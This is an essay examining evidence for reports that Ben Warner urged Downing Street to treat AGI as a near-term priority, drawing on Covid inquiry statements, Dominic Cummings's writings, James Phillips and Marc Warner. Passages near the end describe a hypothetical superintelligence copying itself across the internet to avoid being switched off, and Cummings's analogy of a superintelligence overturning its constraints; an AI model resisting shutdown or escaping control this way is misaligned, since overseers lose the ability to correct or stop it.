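# Ben Warner's reported warnings about AGI inside Downing Street

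## Ben Warner's role in Downing Street and the claim about AGI

Ben Warner, a British physicist turned data scientist, advised Boris Johnson, then prime minister, from December 2019 to May 2021 and founded 10DS, the data science unit at 10 Downing Street. While there, he reportedly argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, was coming soon and that the government should treat it as a national priority. If this account is accurate, his warning is of some historical interest because it came before 2023, when the government set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models and held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

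Warner studied physics at Oxford and took a doctorate at University College London, where he used a scanning tunnelling microscope to study how a surface changes the magnetism of single molecules. In September 2015 he went to ASI Data Science (now Faculty), which his brother Marc had co-founded. He told the public inquiry into Covid-19 that he had meant to learn machine learning there and apply it to physics (Warner, 2023, *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner*). He stayed, and from 2016 he led a team of data scientists. He advised large companies and the government on AI and helped write an official guide to using it in the public sector.

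Accounts differ on how large a part Warner played in Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit in the 2016 referendum. LSE's *Ben Warner* describes him as the architect of the campaign's data and marketing strategy. Warner told the inquiry only that he had worked on the campaign as a data science consultant while at ASI. His account deserves more weight because he signed it knowing that a false statement could bring legal proceedings. There is less dispute about his work on the 2019 general election. He left Faculty that September to work on polling at Hanbury Strategy, a consultancy, where his team's model predicted 364 seats for the Conservatives, one fewer than they won.

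### What the post allowed him to do

Warner started at No 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after the general election, and left on 18 May 2021. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had suggested him because he thought No 10 needed more people who understood data. Warner was a special adviser, a temporary official who normally gives ministers political advice. By his own account he was an odd fit, because he wasn't a Conservative Party member or an expert on Westminster. No 10 appointed him this way mainly because it was quick. The role also let him report directly to Cummings and work across departments.

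His formal title, which later biographies give, was chief adviser on digital and data, but he learned of it from the personnel department in early 2021 and never used it. He reported to Cummings for about a year and then, for about the last six months, to Dan Rosenfield, Johnson's chief of staff. He worked largely on his own initiative under both.

Warner had good access but little authority. In *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)*, Warner (2025) wrote that he had no direct "levers" over the Treasury and no official role at the business department, which then ran science policy. He described his role with the Treasury as "largely to influence and, where I could, advise". His background brought him into many discussions of science and technology policy, and he gave as examples data protection and ARIA, the agency for ambitious research that the government was then planning.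 If he spoke about AGI in the ordinary course of his job, he may have done so in these discussions.

Warner could also have raised AGI in conversation with his boss, Cummings, the most powerful adviser in the building, without writing anything down. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Cummings wrote that improving science, technology and data took up much of his time outside Covid, and he had put AGI safety in the title of a blog post, *On the referendum #31*, before he joined Johnson. Warner could not have made AGI a priority by himself, because he had no budget or department with which to act on it.

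### 10DS and the pandemic

Warner told the inquiry that when he arrived, No 10 had no analysts and nobody who specialised in science, data or technology. It had people to run the computers but nobody to build new tools. The pandemic exposed the gap. In about May 2020, after the government published its plan for leaving the first lockdown, Warner and Cummings agreed that Warner would step back from the immediate Covid response and work on the government's use of data, including the unit that became 10DS.

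Warner started the unit with staff borrowed from the Office for National Statistics and elsewhere. The Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Ben Henshall* lists Henshall, a civil servant, as a co-founder. By June, Warner had concluded that people would not rely on the unit, or expect it to last, until a civil servant led it. No 10 advertised the post in July, and Laura Gilbert, described as the founding director on LSE's page *Dr Laura Gilbert*, took over in September. Warner wanted her to build the unit to her own vision, so he turned to the use of data across government.

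In his first statement, Warner said the data unit's purpose was to provide better analysis in No 10, challenge and feedback, and wider use of data across government. The unit's official description, No10's *10 Data Science*, is much the same. In a 2026 interview, Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, he said he had wanted No 10 to become "a more intelligent customer" when it dealt with technology and data. The 2020 job advert, which Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to Beef Up Cummings's Data Unit* (2021) quoted, set out plans for teams for data engineering and data science, a "skunkworks" (a small group free to experiment) and a unit for deeper analysis. All of this concerns the use of data in decisions, not the future of AI.

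Critics at the time understood the unit in the same way. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Lloyd objected that much of the data departments held was too poor for good analysis, that the information pack for applicants left out ethics, and that "challenge" from Downing Street might only put departments on the defensive. According to LSE's biography of Warner, which dates from 2025 or later, 10DS was founded to speed up the adoption of "AI and data". This still refers to using AI tools, but AI now comes first, so a later reader might mistake 10DS for an AI policy unit.

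*How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2020) reports that Warner's original task was to reorganise how Britain uses its official statistics, linking household records on education, income, benefits, health and crime that different departments held separately. He spent much of January 2020 on HS2, the high-speed railway. On 12 February he observed a ministerial pandemic exercise, and the next day he attended his first meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. He went to almost all its meetings from then on. By mid-March Ben Warner and Cummings were showing Johnson the case for a lockdown, according to a New Statesman profile of Marc Warner.

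Much of the new unit's work also shifted to Covid. Henshall helped the government's emergency planners build their data dashboard, and Catherine Cutts, a data scientist on secondment, worked with the Covid Taskforce. Warner's part in the response shrank from late summer 2020, though he stayed involved until he left. If he did press the case for AGI, he more likely did so in his first weeks in the job or after May 2020, since the months around the first lockdown left little time for it.

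### AI in 2019 and 2020

The later period happens to begin with a notable advance in language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI, an American AI company, had announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could continue a prompt for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. OpenAI held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Given a few examples of a new task, GPT-3 could often do it without further training, but it also made frequent elementary mistakes.

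Most of the improvement had come from making the same kind of system larger, so a believer in AGI could argue that more computing power would improve it much further. A sceptic could answer that fluent text is poor evidence of general ability, and that nobody knew where the gains would stop. Much other progress was in specialised systems. In late 2020 Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, was covering attempts to use neural networks to approximate chemistry calculations that require a lot of computing power. These were impressive, but they did not look like a machine that could do nearly any intellectual task. ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public, did not appear until November 2022.

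Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is a stronger notion than AGI. A peer retiring from the House of Lords went further in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, writing of AI "vastly more capable than humans across every domain". A system could qualify as AGI without being superintelligent, and a person might think AGI is near but superintelligence is remote. Testimony that an adviser worried about one is therefore not quite testimony about the other.

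Few officials could have drawn any of these distinctions. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined No 10 in 2020, told Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, that technical expertise in government was "very often completely absent". When Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that AI models could carry someone else's politics, one of them asked, "What's AI?" When the government did deal with AI, it often treated it as a tool for public services, as in the guide that Warner had helped to write. Someone who saw AI this way had no obvious reason to think AGI was a matter for the prime minister. This explains why a warning might have found few listeners, but it is not evidence that Warner gave one.

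### Three claims in one

The story about Warner runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that Warner raised AGI in No 10 at all. A single conversation would make it true, and an email, notes or a witness could establish it. Given his profession and who he worked for, it would not be very surprising.

The claim that Ben Warner called AGI near-term and a national priority is much stronger than the claim that he discussed it, since many people who work in AI discuss AGI as a distant possibility or an interesting research problem. To support the stronger claim, a source would have to report that he gave some timescale and asked the state for something, such as money, staff or the prime minister's attention. Evidence that he was enthusiastic about AI in general, or wanted more of it in public services, would not be enough. His brother Marc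 told the New Statesman that he first came to AI through an interest in its safety, but Marc's views are not evidence of Ben's.

The claim that Warner's warning changed later policy requires evidence that it reached the people who made that policy, and that they would otherwise have acted differently or later. He had left No 10 about two years before the government began its work on advanced AI in 2023. Even if he gave the warning in the strongest terms, it may not have had that effect.

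### Two kinds of record

Evidence for the AGI claim could be a contemporaneous record, made at the time, or a retrospective account, given afterwards, when the outcome may have coloured memory. A note from Warner's Covid work is an example of the first. At a SAGE meeting on 13 March 2020, David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote "We are not ready" on a piece of paper, and Warner amended it to "We are f\*\*\*\*\*". The Covid inquiry displayed the paper in 2023, as *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (Jersey Evening Post, 2023) reported. The note shows that Warner was alarmed that day, without relying on either man's memory. A similar note from 2020 with "AGI" on it, in his handwriting, would be strong evidence that he had the subject in mind.

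Even records made at the time can mislead. In September 2020 Warner wrote in his notebook of a "bet we can make it through winter", which seems to express confidence. He later explained that he meant the country would be taking a bet, not that he would take it himself. He also warned the inquiry that his notes sometimes record other people's opinions, including ones he disagreed with.

The main problem with retrospective accounts is hindsight. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, a former No 10 adviser wrote in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team had grown worried after talking to AI researchers, some of whom believed superintelligence was closer than the public knew. He may well remember correctly, but ChatGPT had appeared by then, and having worried early had become a mark of good judgement. It is even more so now that a prime minister, Andy Burnham, has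 warned that AI could outpace human control, as PoliticsHome reported in *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). People can also misremember who said what, which is a real risk here because two brothers named Warner, both with doctorates in physics and both from Faculty, were in Johnson's study in March 2020 to work on the same plan.

This is why it matters to have corroboration from a source that does not depend on the person who made the claim. Two former colleagues would corroborate one another if each had heard Warner speak about AGI, but not if they had only heard the story from Cummings.

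The lack of a document showing that Warner raised AGI is weak evidence that he didn't. No 10 could not recover his emails from 30 September to 16 November 2020, and he recalled that many of his exchanges in his later months there were short conversations outside meetings. The inquiry asked him about Covid, so he had no particular reason to bring up AGI. He could easily have mentioned it to Cummings in a corridor without leaving a record. The lack of documents would be stronger evidence against a claim that AGI was a national priority, because the government can hardly pursue one without budgets, submissions to ministers and requests to departments.

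## What Dominic Cummings has written and said

If Warner warned anyone in No 10 about AGI, Cummings is the person most likely to have heard it. He was Warner's boss, and he was writing about AGI before either of them worked there. He has publicly credited Warner with work on Covid, but there is no known post, tweet or interview in which he credits him with raising AGI. His statements do show what he believed about AI at different dates and how much of his time in office he spent on it.

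### Before Warner arrived

Cummings published *On the referendum #31*, the blog post with AGI safety in its title, around the start of March 2019. That was nearly five months before he joined Johnson and nine before Warner started at No 10. Much of the post is about how armed forces buy technology, but the later part is about AGI.

Cummings began with OpenAI's calculation that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three and a half months. An analyst had calculated that at this rate a single experiment would cost $200 billion within five or six years. The analyst treated that sum as a ceiling because it was about 1% of American GDP, the same share that the Manhattan Project had cost. Cummings thought the ceiling was too low. He argued that if the US government came to see AI as an existential struggle with China, it might spend at the rate of the Cold War defence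 budget, at least five to eight times as much.

He then turned to the alignment problem, which is how to guarantee that a system more intelligent than people acts in their interests. He saw a dilemma. Secretive, centralised institutions had looked after nuclear weapons badly, which was a reason to develop AGI in the open. But open systems become safe through trial and error, and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that the first attempt has to work when a system is smarter than its makers.

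Cummings said he could not judge between experts who disagreed about when AGI would arrive. He cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He also cited two physicists he considered among the smartest people he had ever spoken to, who thought that AGI would probably need dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize and would rather have bet on 50 to 80 years than on 20. Near the end he wrote that we "may have decades for AGI", whereas a disaster with weapons of mass destruction could come tomorrow.

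So in early 2019 Cummings took AGI very seriously but did not believe it was near. If he came to believe so while in office, Warner may have been the reason, but so may GPT-3 or the AI researchers he followed. Cummings did not name the two physicists, and he knew physicists other than Warner, so Warner may not have been one of them. If he was, he then expected AGI to take half a century or more, which would not support the story.

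Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt into Downing Street on 24 July 2019, Johnson's first day as prime minister. Hsu (2019), in *Dominic Cummings "de facto chief executive" for UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson*, noted it the same day and called it "Great messaging!" A week later, Leslie (2019), in *What does Dominic Cummings want?*, described it from a press photograph. Clifford, who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, also linked to a picture and told readers not to be surprised. Cummings's reason for wearing the shirt is harder to verify. More than three years later, he said he had wanted to make people reflect on politics and technology. Leslie had interpreted his casual clothes as a sign that he was an outsider and meant to remain one. Whatever his reason, Cummings was publicising an AI laboratory months before Warner joined him.

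### After he left

Cummings left No 10 in November 2020 and gave his first long public account of his time there in evidence to MPs in May 2021. The New Statesman reported that he testified that Marc Warner had told him the plan to pursue herd immunity "could easily be mad", and that less than a fortnight later he had called in Marc and his brother Ben to work on an alternative. So he was willing to share credit with Ben Warner on the pandemic. He did not credit him with anything on AGI, but that means little because the MPs were asking about Covid.

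A month later he answered questions from subscribers to his newsletter. According to the Guardian, he said that AGI could give its owner "the power to subdue everyone" and that he would have ordered a focus on it had he stayed. This is good evidence that he saw AGI as a question of state power well before ChatGPT appeared. But it also weakens the strongest version of the story about Warner, because Cummings had presumably not ordered that focus by the time he left. Whatever Warner told him during their roughly eleven months working together had not led him to make AGI a priority.

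Cummings made his longest statement on superintelligence in *Snippets 10*, in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. He retold the career of Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, as though Bismarck had been a superintelligence. The king gave Bismarck power in 1862 to win a quarrel with the liberals, and Bismarck then rewrote the constitution that people had expected to restrain him. Cummings concluded that safeguards built for ordinary people fail against extreme intelligence combined with political skill. He added that AI systems trained on the internet would imitate such skill more and more closely. The analogy gives a reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence without showing that one is likely to arrive soon.

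In the same post he wrote that he had followed the debate about AI since 2000, when he read an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on why the future might not need people. He also wrote that in January 2020 he had started building a data science team for the prime minister's office, which "was intended to help No10 deal with AI generally".

Cummings comes closest to connecting Ben Warner with AI policy in that remark about the team, which became 10DS, the unit Warner set up. But he did not name him, and he was writing three years after the event. The only Warner in the post is Marc, whose Twitter account is one of twelve that Cummings recommended. Cummings may have had a broader purpose in mind than the better use of data that Warner described, or he may have meant only that people who understood data could also advise on AI. Either could be true without anyone having been thinking about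 AGI.

Cummings remembered 2022, not 2020, as the year of alarm about AI. He compared it to the first weeks of the pandemic, when anyone talking to the right people could see a "tsunami" that politicians were ignoring. He wrote that the civil service could not act fast on AI unless the prime minister made it a top personal priority and found new money for it. He did not suggest that Johnson had done either. In his account elsewhere, Johnson's only lasting enthusiasms in government were trains, buses, bike lanes, grand buildings and a bridge or tunnel to Ireland.

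Cummings gives his fullest description of how he spent 2020 in *Q&A*, a long page of questions and answers on his newsletter site. He published a draft on 3 June, evidently in 2023, and has added to it since. He lists sixteen areas of work apart from Covid, and AI comes up in three of them. In one, he mentions the data science team and its recruits, including James Phillips and the AI researcher Logan Graham. He includes "AI and drones" in an entry mostly about energy, and complains about European regulation of data and AI in an entry on cutting rules.

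AGI is not on the list. Nuclear weapons have a long entry, and Cummings writes that he spent much more of 2020 on them than on politics. The omission of AGI is more telling than most others in this story because, by mid-2023, AGI was a fashionable subject and Cummings was keen to show that he had seen the importance of AI early. If he had spent much time on AGI in No 10, he would have had good reason to say so.

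The omission of Warner's name is less telling, because Cummings generally writes "I" or "we" about projects in which other people did much of the work. In the same *Q&A* he describes the 2019 election model, which a data science team ran from a secret office next to the Spectator. This was evidently Warner's team, but Cummings does not name him there either. A reader therefore cannot infer that Warner had no part in something because Cummings does not mention him.

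Cummings writes in the *Q&A* that he and many others had urged Westminster to concentrate on AI, and that people still thought this "deeply eccentric" in January 2020. In November 2023 he mentioned the T-shirt again to Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, and said that people had found an interest in AI "extremely eccentric" in 2019 and 2020. If he is right, few people would have taken an adviser seriously for pressing for work on AGI. But he may have been describing only how people saw him.

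Patel's interview *Dominic Cummings* also gives some idea of what occupied the people Cummings had brought in. He said that they included experts in data science and AI, but did not name them. As an example, he described a conversation with officials about past data projects that had taken two and a half years. The work itself had taken eight to twelve weeks, and departments had spent the rest of the time emailing one another about legal permissions. He said No 10 should keep work going on science and technology, productivity, defence and procurement while the prime minister dealt with crises. In a conversation that City Journal published, he predicted that AI would make the future "unbelievably chaotic", as railways and the telegraph had once upset the distribution of power, but this prediction is not evidence of what anyone said in 2020.

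### His reliability as a witness

Cummings benefits from having been early, because he sells subscriptions to a newsletter and much of its appeal is the idea that he notices things before Westminster does. In the *Q&A* he lists many conventional opinions that he considers foolish, including that he was mad to press the Ministry of Defence on drones and AI, and mad to set up a "data science/AI team" for the prime minister. He has less to gain from saying that somebody else was early. If he one day credited Warner with the warning, that would count for a little more than his claims about himself, but only a little, because he had picked Warner for the job.

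Cummings has exaggerated his foresight before. In May 2020, while defending his journey to Durham during lockdown, he told reporters he had written about the threat of coronaviruses the previous year. Archived copies of his blog show that he added the passage on coronaviruses to a March 2019 post only in April 2020. The original post did warn that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and the new passage quoted an article he had already cited. He had a real record of worrying about pandemics, but he made it look more specific than it was. If he had talked about AI in general in 2020, he could just as easily have remembered it, after ChatGPT, as talk about AGI.

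There is no sign that he did the same to his post on AGI. He wrote there that OpenAI had not yet released the full version of GPT-2, which it did in November 2019, and the AGI material is too long and too closely tied to the rest to look like a later insertion. The writer Gwern Branwen also keeps a copy on a separate website. In *Snippets 10*, Cummings was open about his changes. He told readers he had first called Bismarck an "AGI" and then switched to "Super-intelligence" to avoid confusion, and he marked a correction about a Soviet mole in the CIA.

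Cummings is at his best as a witness in his evidence on the pandemic, because he had documents. In the House of Commons transcript, he reads out messages from 25 January 2020 in which he asked Matt Hancock, the health secretary, about preparations and said he would look into them himself. Hancock replied that full plans existed and that his department was testing them. Cummings then apologised to the MPs for not following this up as he should have done. The messages support his claim to have asked early, and a witness who only wanted to look good would have left out the apology.

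Two years later, in the *Q&A*, he told the story less generously. He writes that he asked Hancock to prepare serious plans and have outsiders challenge the existing ones, and that "Obviously this didn't happen". In that entry he mentions neither Hancock's assurance nor his own failure to pursue the matter. The main fact is the same in both versions, but the second shifts the blame. This is a reason to prefer his messages and sworn evidence to his newsletter, which contains nearly everything he has written about AI in No 10.

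Warner's evidence to the Covid inquiry supports Cummings on some of the background. Cummings has often complained that No 10 had worse tools than an ordinary undergraduate, and Warner described something similar. Warner is a former colleague of Cummings and not neutral, but he was drawing on his own memory of No 10. Cummings says he started setting up the data unit in January 2020, while Warner dates his own work on it from about May. Both can be right if Cummings is counting from his first efforts to hire people. Cummings concedes that the team came too late to help much with the first wave of Covid, which fits Warner's dates.

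A week after Cummings left Downing Street, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a hostile account that still matches his own description of what he was trying to do. It argued that he had dreamed of "government by data" and had "flunked it" when he got his chance in the pandemic. He would reject that verdict and blame Johnson.

Cummings's claims about AI work in No 10 seem to have grown over time. When he discussed working for Rishi Sunak in 2022, he made AI one of his conditions. He has since written that in 2019 and 2020 he had "started crucial work" on AI and the other subjects he raised with Sunak. The data science team and the meetings on AI and drones could justify that phrase, but they would not justify taking it to include AGI.

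### The dispute over 10DS

Cummings has also made claims about what happened to 10DS, the unit that Warner founded, and these are easier to test. In March 2023 he wrote that Johnson had marginalised it and that Liz Truss had moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day in the job, in September 2022. He called this "active vandalism". He was milder in the *Q&A*, writing that the team had survived and done outstanding work, although it now formally belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. He added that Truss had tried to get rid of it. In 2024 he reportedly said that 10DS was being destroyed.

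If he meant the unit was about to disappear, he was wrong. In April 2025, *Robots at No 10* (Sylvester, 2025) reported that the Downing Street data science team, still called 10DS, was about to gain 20 "innovation fellows", technical experts from outside government. Morgan McSweeney, chief of staff to then prime minister Keir Starmer, had also run a competition for officials with ideas about AI. Of the 1,500 entrants, the ten who passed the maths test won places at an event in No 10 to work on real government problems.

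Sylvester's findings about the expansion are compatible with Cummings's complaint that the unit had earlier lost its place beside the prime minister. A unit can lose staff and influence under one prime minister and regain them under another, and Starmer's team was trying to bring in outsiders, much as Cummings had.

In her account, Starmer hoped AI would raise productivity in public services. One example was software that transcribes interviews by social workers, doctors and probation officers and turns them into reports, so that staff have more time for the people in their care. This is close to the purpose Warner gave for the unit, but very different from preparing the country for AGI.

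## Warner's own words, official records and colleagues' accounts

Since leaving No 10, Ben Warner has given the Covid inquiry two long statements and talked in the press about his time in Downing Street. No known statement, interview or article quotes him on AGI.

### What Warner has said about AI

In his 81-page first statement to the inquiry, Warner mentions AI only when he describes his job before government, which is unsurprising in evidence about Covid.

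Warner wrote that he left in May 2021 because he had met most of his original goals, with good people in place at No 10 and a system that gave them a chance of success. He could hardly have felt that way in 2021 if he had joined to make AGI a national priority, but he may have taken up the subject after he arrived or counted it among the goals he had not met.

Warner gave the fullest account of his present views in a July 2026 interview with Government Transformation, as co-founder of Electric Twin, which builds AI models to predict how a population would answer a survey question. He would like departments to try out policies on these simulated audiences first. As AI tools improve, he expects them to help with problems such as obesity and climate change, which depend on how people behave. He was modest about his own foresight. Had he lived in 18th-century England, he said, "I won't pretend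 that I would have predicted the railways". That is a strange thing to say for anyone who wants credit for having foreseen AGI, though he said it in passing, and a person can expect a great change without claiming to know its form.

Warner came closest to calling AI a national priority when he said that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were spending billions, so a government spending millions should ask whether it was being ambitious enough. He also wanted science and technology at the centre of government, instead of in a small department with "no levers of power". He expressed these views in 2026, and they concern using AI and organising Whitehall. They also suit his business, Electric Twin, which wants to sell to the government. In the same interview, he complained about the paperwork this involves.

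If Warner did once press the case about AGI, he may not have mentioned it because the interviewer did not ask. Former advisers also have a duty to keep official business confidential, but this is only a partial explanation. Warner was willing to say that he had worked on Johnson's ten-point plan for a green industrial revolution and that No 10 had lacked survey data for it. Saying that he had worried about AGI would have revealed no more than that. His business could influence him either way, since an early warning would reflect well on the founder of an AI company, but talk of uncontrollable machines might put off the officials he hopes to sell to. His silence makes it somewhat less likely that AGI was a large part of his work in No 10, but it is hardly evidence on whether he ever raised the subject.

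### The papers that would settle it

An email from Warner to Cummings about AGI, a briefing for Johnson, the minutes of a meeting or an early plan for 10DS that gave the unit a role in preparing for AGI would settle whether Warner raised the subject. These records might not show whether he called AGI near or urgent.

During the pandemic, Warner usually put his concerns in writing when he thought the government was ignoring a danger. On 8 March 2020 he emailed Cummings and one of Johnson's private secretaries to say that people were confusing a communications plan with the decisions they would have to make. On 13 March he began a document arguing for a change of strategy, and the next day he wrote a briefing with his brother Marc and the epidemiologist Laura Pimpin. Before the second lockdown he made three slides that told "a very simple story" about the need to act. If he had campaigned on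 AGI in the same way, there should be similar papers. But Covid was an emergency and part of his job, and he may have had no such occasion to write about AGI.

In his second statement, Warner recalled that outside meetings he and Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, mostly had short, informal exchanges. He said he had no memory or record of ever emailing, messaging or phoning Sunak directly.

The Covid inquiry's disclosures are a poor place to look for warnings about AGI because of how Warner assembled his evidence. He asked No 10 for every email he had sent, and for those he had received from eighteen people he thought likely to have written to him about Covid, including Cummings and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. He then went through the messages and tagged the ones that might help with his statement, and the key emails among these became exhibits. If he had emailed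 Cummings about AGI, he would probably have come across the message again in 2023 but had no reason to tag it.

He added emails from the Treasury, the business department and others for the second statement, on the economic response. Neither statement names James Phillips, the former No 10 adviser who has written about AI researchers' fears, as a sender.

Warner could probably answer the question better than anyone relying on the archives now open to the public. He has reread the emails he sent, except those No 10 could not recover.

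A search of No 10's email system alone could miss many of Warner's records. He found printed copies of emails that were no longer in his inbox. One of his two work laptops had no access to No 10's systems, and he wrote some early documents in a personal Google account. He did not rely on his WhatsApp messages for his first statement, though he promised to give them to the inquiry.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published both statements but not all the underlying material. Its *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023) lists only an extract even of the strategy document Warner began on 13 March 2020.

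Warner's paper "Six Projects to Transform Whitehall", which was not mainly about Covid, looks like the most promising exhibit. He told the inquiry about only one of the six projects, a pool of skilled people whom the government could move quickly to urgent problems. The title suggests civil service reform, so the paper may well not mention AGI, but it is known to exist and sets out what he wanted the government to do. He also gave the inquiry papers on the founding of 10DS. If they mention advanced AI, they would support Cummings's later remark that he had meant the data science team to help No 10 deal with AI generally.

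Records of Warner's work outside the pandemic would be better still. He discussed science and technology funding with the business department and worked closely on science and innovation policy with Mike Webb, an economist and special adviser in the chancellor's office. Webb would be a useful witness because he worked for Sunak rather than Cummings. The government normally transfers its files to the National Archives after twenty years, so most of No 10's papers from 2020 may not be open until about 2040.

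### James Phillips's testimony

Phillips, a former adviser, gives the best first-hand evidence that people in No 10 worried about advanced AI before it became a popular subject. He wrote in The Spectator in October 2023 that his team had grown worried after frequent talks with AI researchers. He added that some of the researchers were frightened by what they were building. He said their systems did things they could not understand or predict, and they did not know how to control them.

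Phillips does not say when these conversations took place. Phillips joined No 10 in 2020 and Warner left in May 2021, so they overlapped for well under a year and a half. Phillips's team may have had some or all of the conversations after Warner left. His warning to MPs in 2021 shows that he was thinking about the technology by then, but it was about political bias, a much smaller worry than losing control of a superintelligence.

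Phillips does not name Warner or say which team he means. It could be 10DS, since Cummings has listed Phillips among the recruits he connects with the data science team. Even if it was, Laura Gilbert had led the unit since September 2020, and alarm among its members would not show that Warner, its founder, shared it, let alone started it.

Phillips owed his place in Downing Street to Cummings, and introduces himself as one of Cummings's "weirdos and misfits", the unusual recruits Cummings wanted there. He is therefore a friendly witness on whether Cummings was far-sighted. But he was reporting what researchers had told him and his colleagues, so he did not need to rely on Cummings's word. His account is good evidence that somebody in No 10 was alarmed, but it would support the claim about Warner only if Phillips said he had heard Warner raise AGI.

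Warner also used the article to argue for outside audits of new models and an independent body to assess them, and he suggested limits on computing power. Opening with early alarm inside No 10 suited that argument. That may have led him to make scattered conversations sound more like a settled concern, but it is no reason to think he invented the alarm.

Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), in *Should we fear AI?*, debated what governments should do about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher whom Cummings had cited in 2019, thought that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and wanted development to stop. Phillips replied that no government could achieve a complete halt while America and China distrusted each other. He preferred a shared international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, which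 would work openly on systems that people could understand. He also doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine power, since people could limit what it knew and what it could reach.

Phillips was a lead author of a report on AI for the Tony Blair Institute that includes the same idea of a shared laboratory. The report ranks AI with electricity and the internet and calls for major changes in how the government organises itself.

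Phillips told Yudkowsky that the senior government science advisers he spoke to did not seem to understand what companies such as OpenAI were ultimately trying to build. This was in July 2023, after the release of GPT-4. If he was right, any warning Warner gave in 2020 had made little impression on the officials best placed to understand it.

### Ben Warner and Marc Warner

Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, is the Warner who has publicly called for limits on AGI. He sat on the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, until it closed in the summer of 2023. That June he told the BBC that the government might need to ban some powerful AGI systems, according to Tech Newsday's *Government AI Council member calls for artificial general intelligence regulation* (2023). He distinguished AGI from AI built for particular tasks. He wanted transparency, audits and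 limits on computing power for AGI, and perhaps a ban on algorithms above a certain level of complexity or capability. He thought governments, not technology companies, should make these decisions.

Marc Warner explained his reasoning in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture at Gresham College in London. He began with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot smashes a door when told to be quick, then steps on the cat when told to spare the door. Each new rule prevents the previous accident but allows another, because nobody can list everything that a sensible person would take for granted.

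He then asked his audience to imagine a superintelligence as a chess computer whose board is the whole world. It would pursue its goal with great skill but without malice. If people told it to reduce carbon in the atmosphere, it might copy itself across the internet so that people who make their living from emissions could not switch it off. Designers would therefore need to build in a way to stop it, for example by keeping the system unsure of what people want so that it asks before acting. His argument depends largely on the assumption that a superintelligence would pursue a single goal this relentlessly, which others in the field dispute.

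Warner was more careful about timing. He estimated that training the most modern systems took roughly as much computation as a human brain does in its first 18 years, but warned that such figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude. He said he knew of no scientific reason why people could not build superintelligence, but he did not say it was certain.

Someone could easily mistake one brother for the other. Both have a background in physics, and Marc's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry covers a period when he worked full-time on the Covid response. Ben's first statement shows that they worked closely together. That March, Marc sent him slides criticising the government's strategy, and the brothers had dinner with Cummings on two successive evenings. In September, Ben sent a long email about failures in Covid data to Cummings, two of the most senior civil servants and Marc. Even a careful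 citation may not prevent confusion, since Ben's first statement and Marc's lecture are both dated November 2023.

Ben's brother Marc, a physicist, helped Cummings in No 10 and thinks that AGI may be too dangerous to build freely. Anyone who heard this about "Warner", without the first name, could easily attach it to Ben, who had the Downing Street job. Ben must have known something of Marc's interest in AI safety. That makes it more plausible that the subject came up at work, but it does not show that Ben took Marc's concerns to Johnson.

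No known press report, even one with an anonymous source, describes Ben Warner raising AGI in Downing Street. An October 2023 interview with Marc, which Faculty carries on its website, covers long-term risks from AI at some length but mentions Ben only as the brother who also helped No 10 with Covid. The Jersey Evening Post named Ben in its story about the note he amended at SAGE, based on what David Halpern had told the inquiry. In 2020 the Guardian ran stories that, as Ben recalled, criticised him and Cummings for attending SAGE meetings.

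## Whether the warnings shaped the 2023 taskforce and summit

The country changed prime minister twice between Warner's departure from No 10 and the announcement of the taskforce in April 2023. His argument could have influenced the taskforce or the summit only if it reached Rishi Sunak through a colleague, a document or a conversation.

### From Cummings's departure to Bletchley Park

When Cummings left in November 2020, the government had no national AI strategy. The AI Council, on which Marc Warner sat, explicitly argued for one in its *AI Roadmap* in early 2021, as the University of Birmingham noted. That September, the government's Office for AI published the *National AI Strategy*.

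Most of the strategy concerns investment, the use of AI in the economy, and regulation, but in a short passage near the end the government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from what people want. The Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, which would include checking how much technical expertise the government had. The government also promised to work with defence, the security services and researchers to prevent catastrophes. These were the last two of ten actions in the chapter on governance, and neither had a budget or a deadline.

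This was unusual language for 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and somebody in or near government must have wanted it there. But the strategy treats AGI as a long-term risk, whereas Warner's main point was reportedly that it was near. If he made that point to the drafters, they did not include it.

No known source names the officials who wrote the passage. The government said that the AI Council had played "a key role" in the strategy as a whole, so its members, including Marc Warner, may have advocated for the passage. Some people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AGI, have credited *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks. That is plausible, since the think tank exists to press for such commitments, but those crediting the report were sympathetic to the think tank's work.

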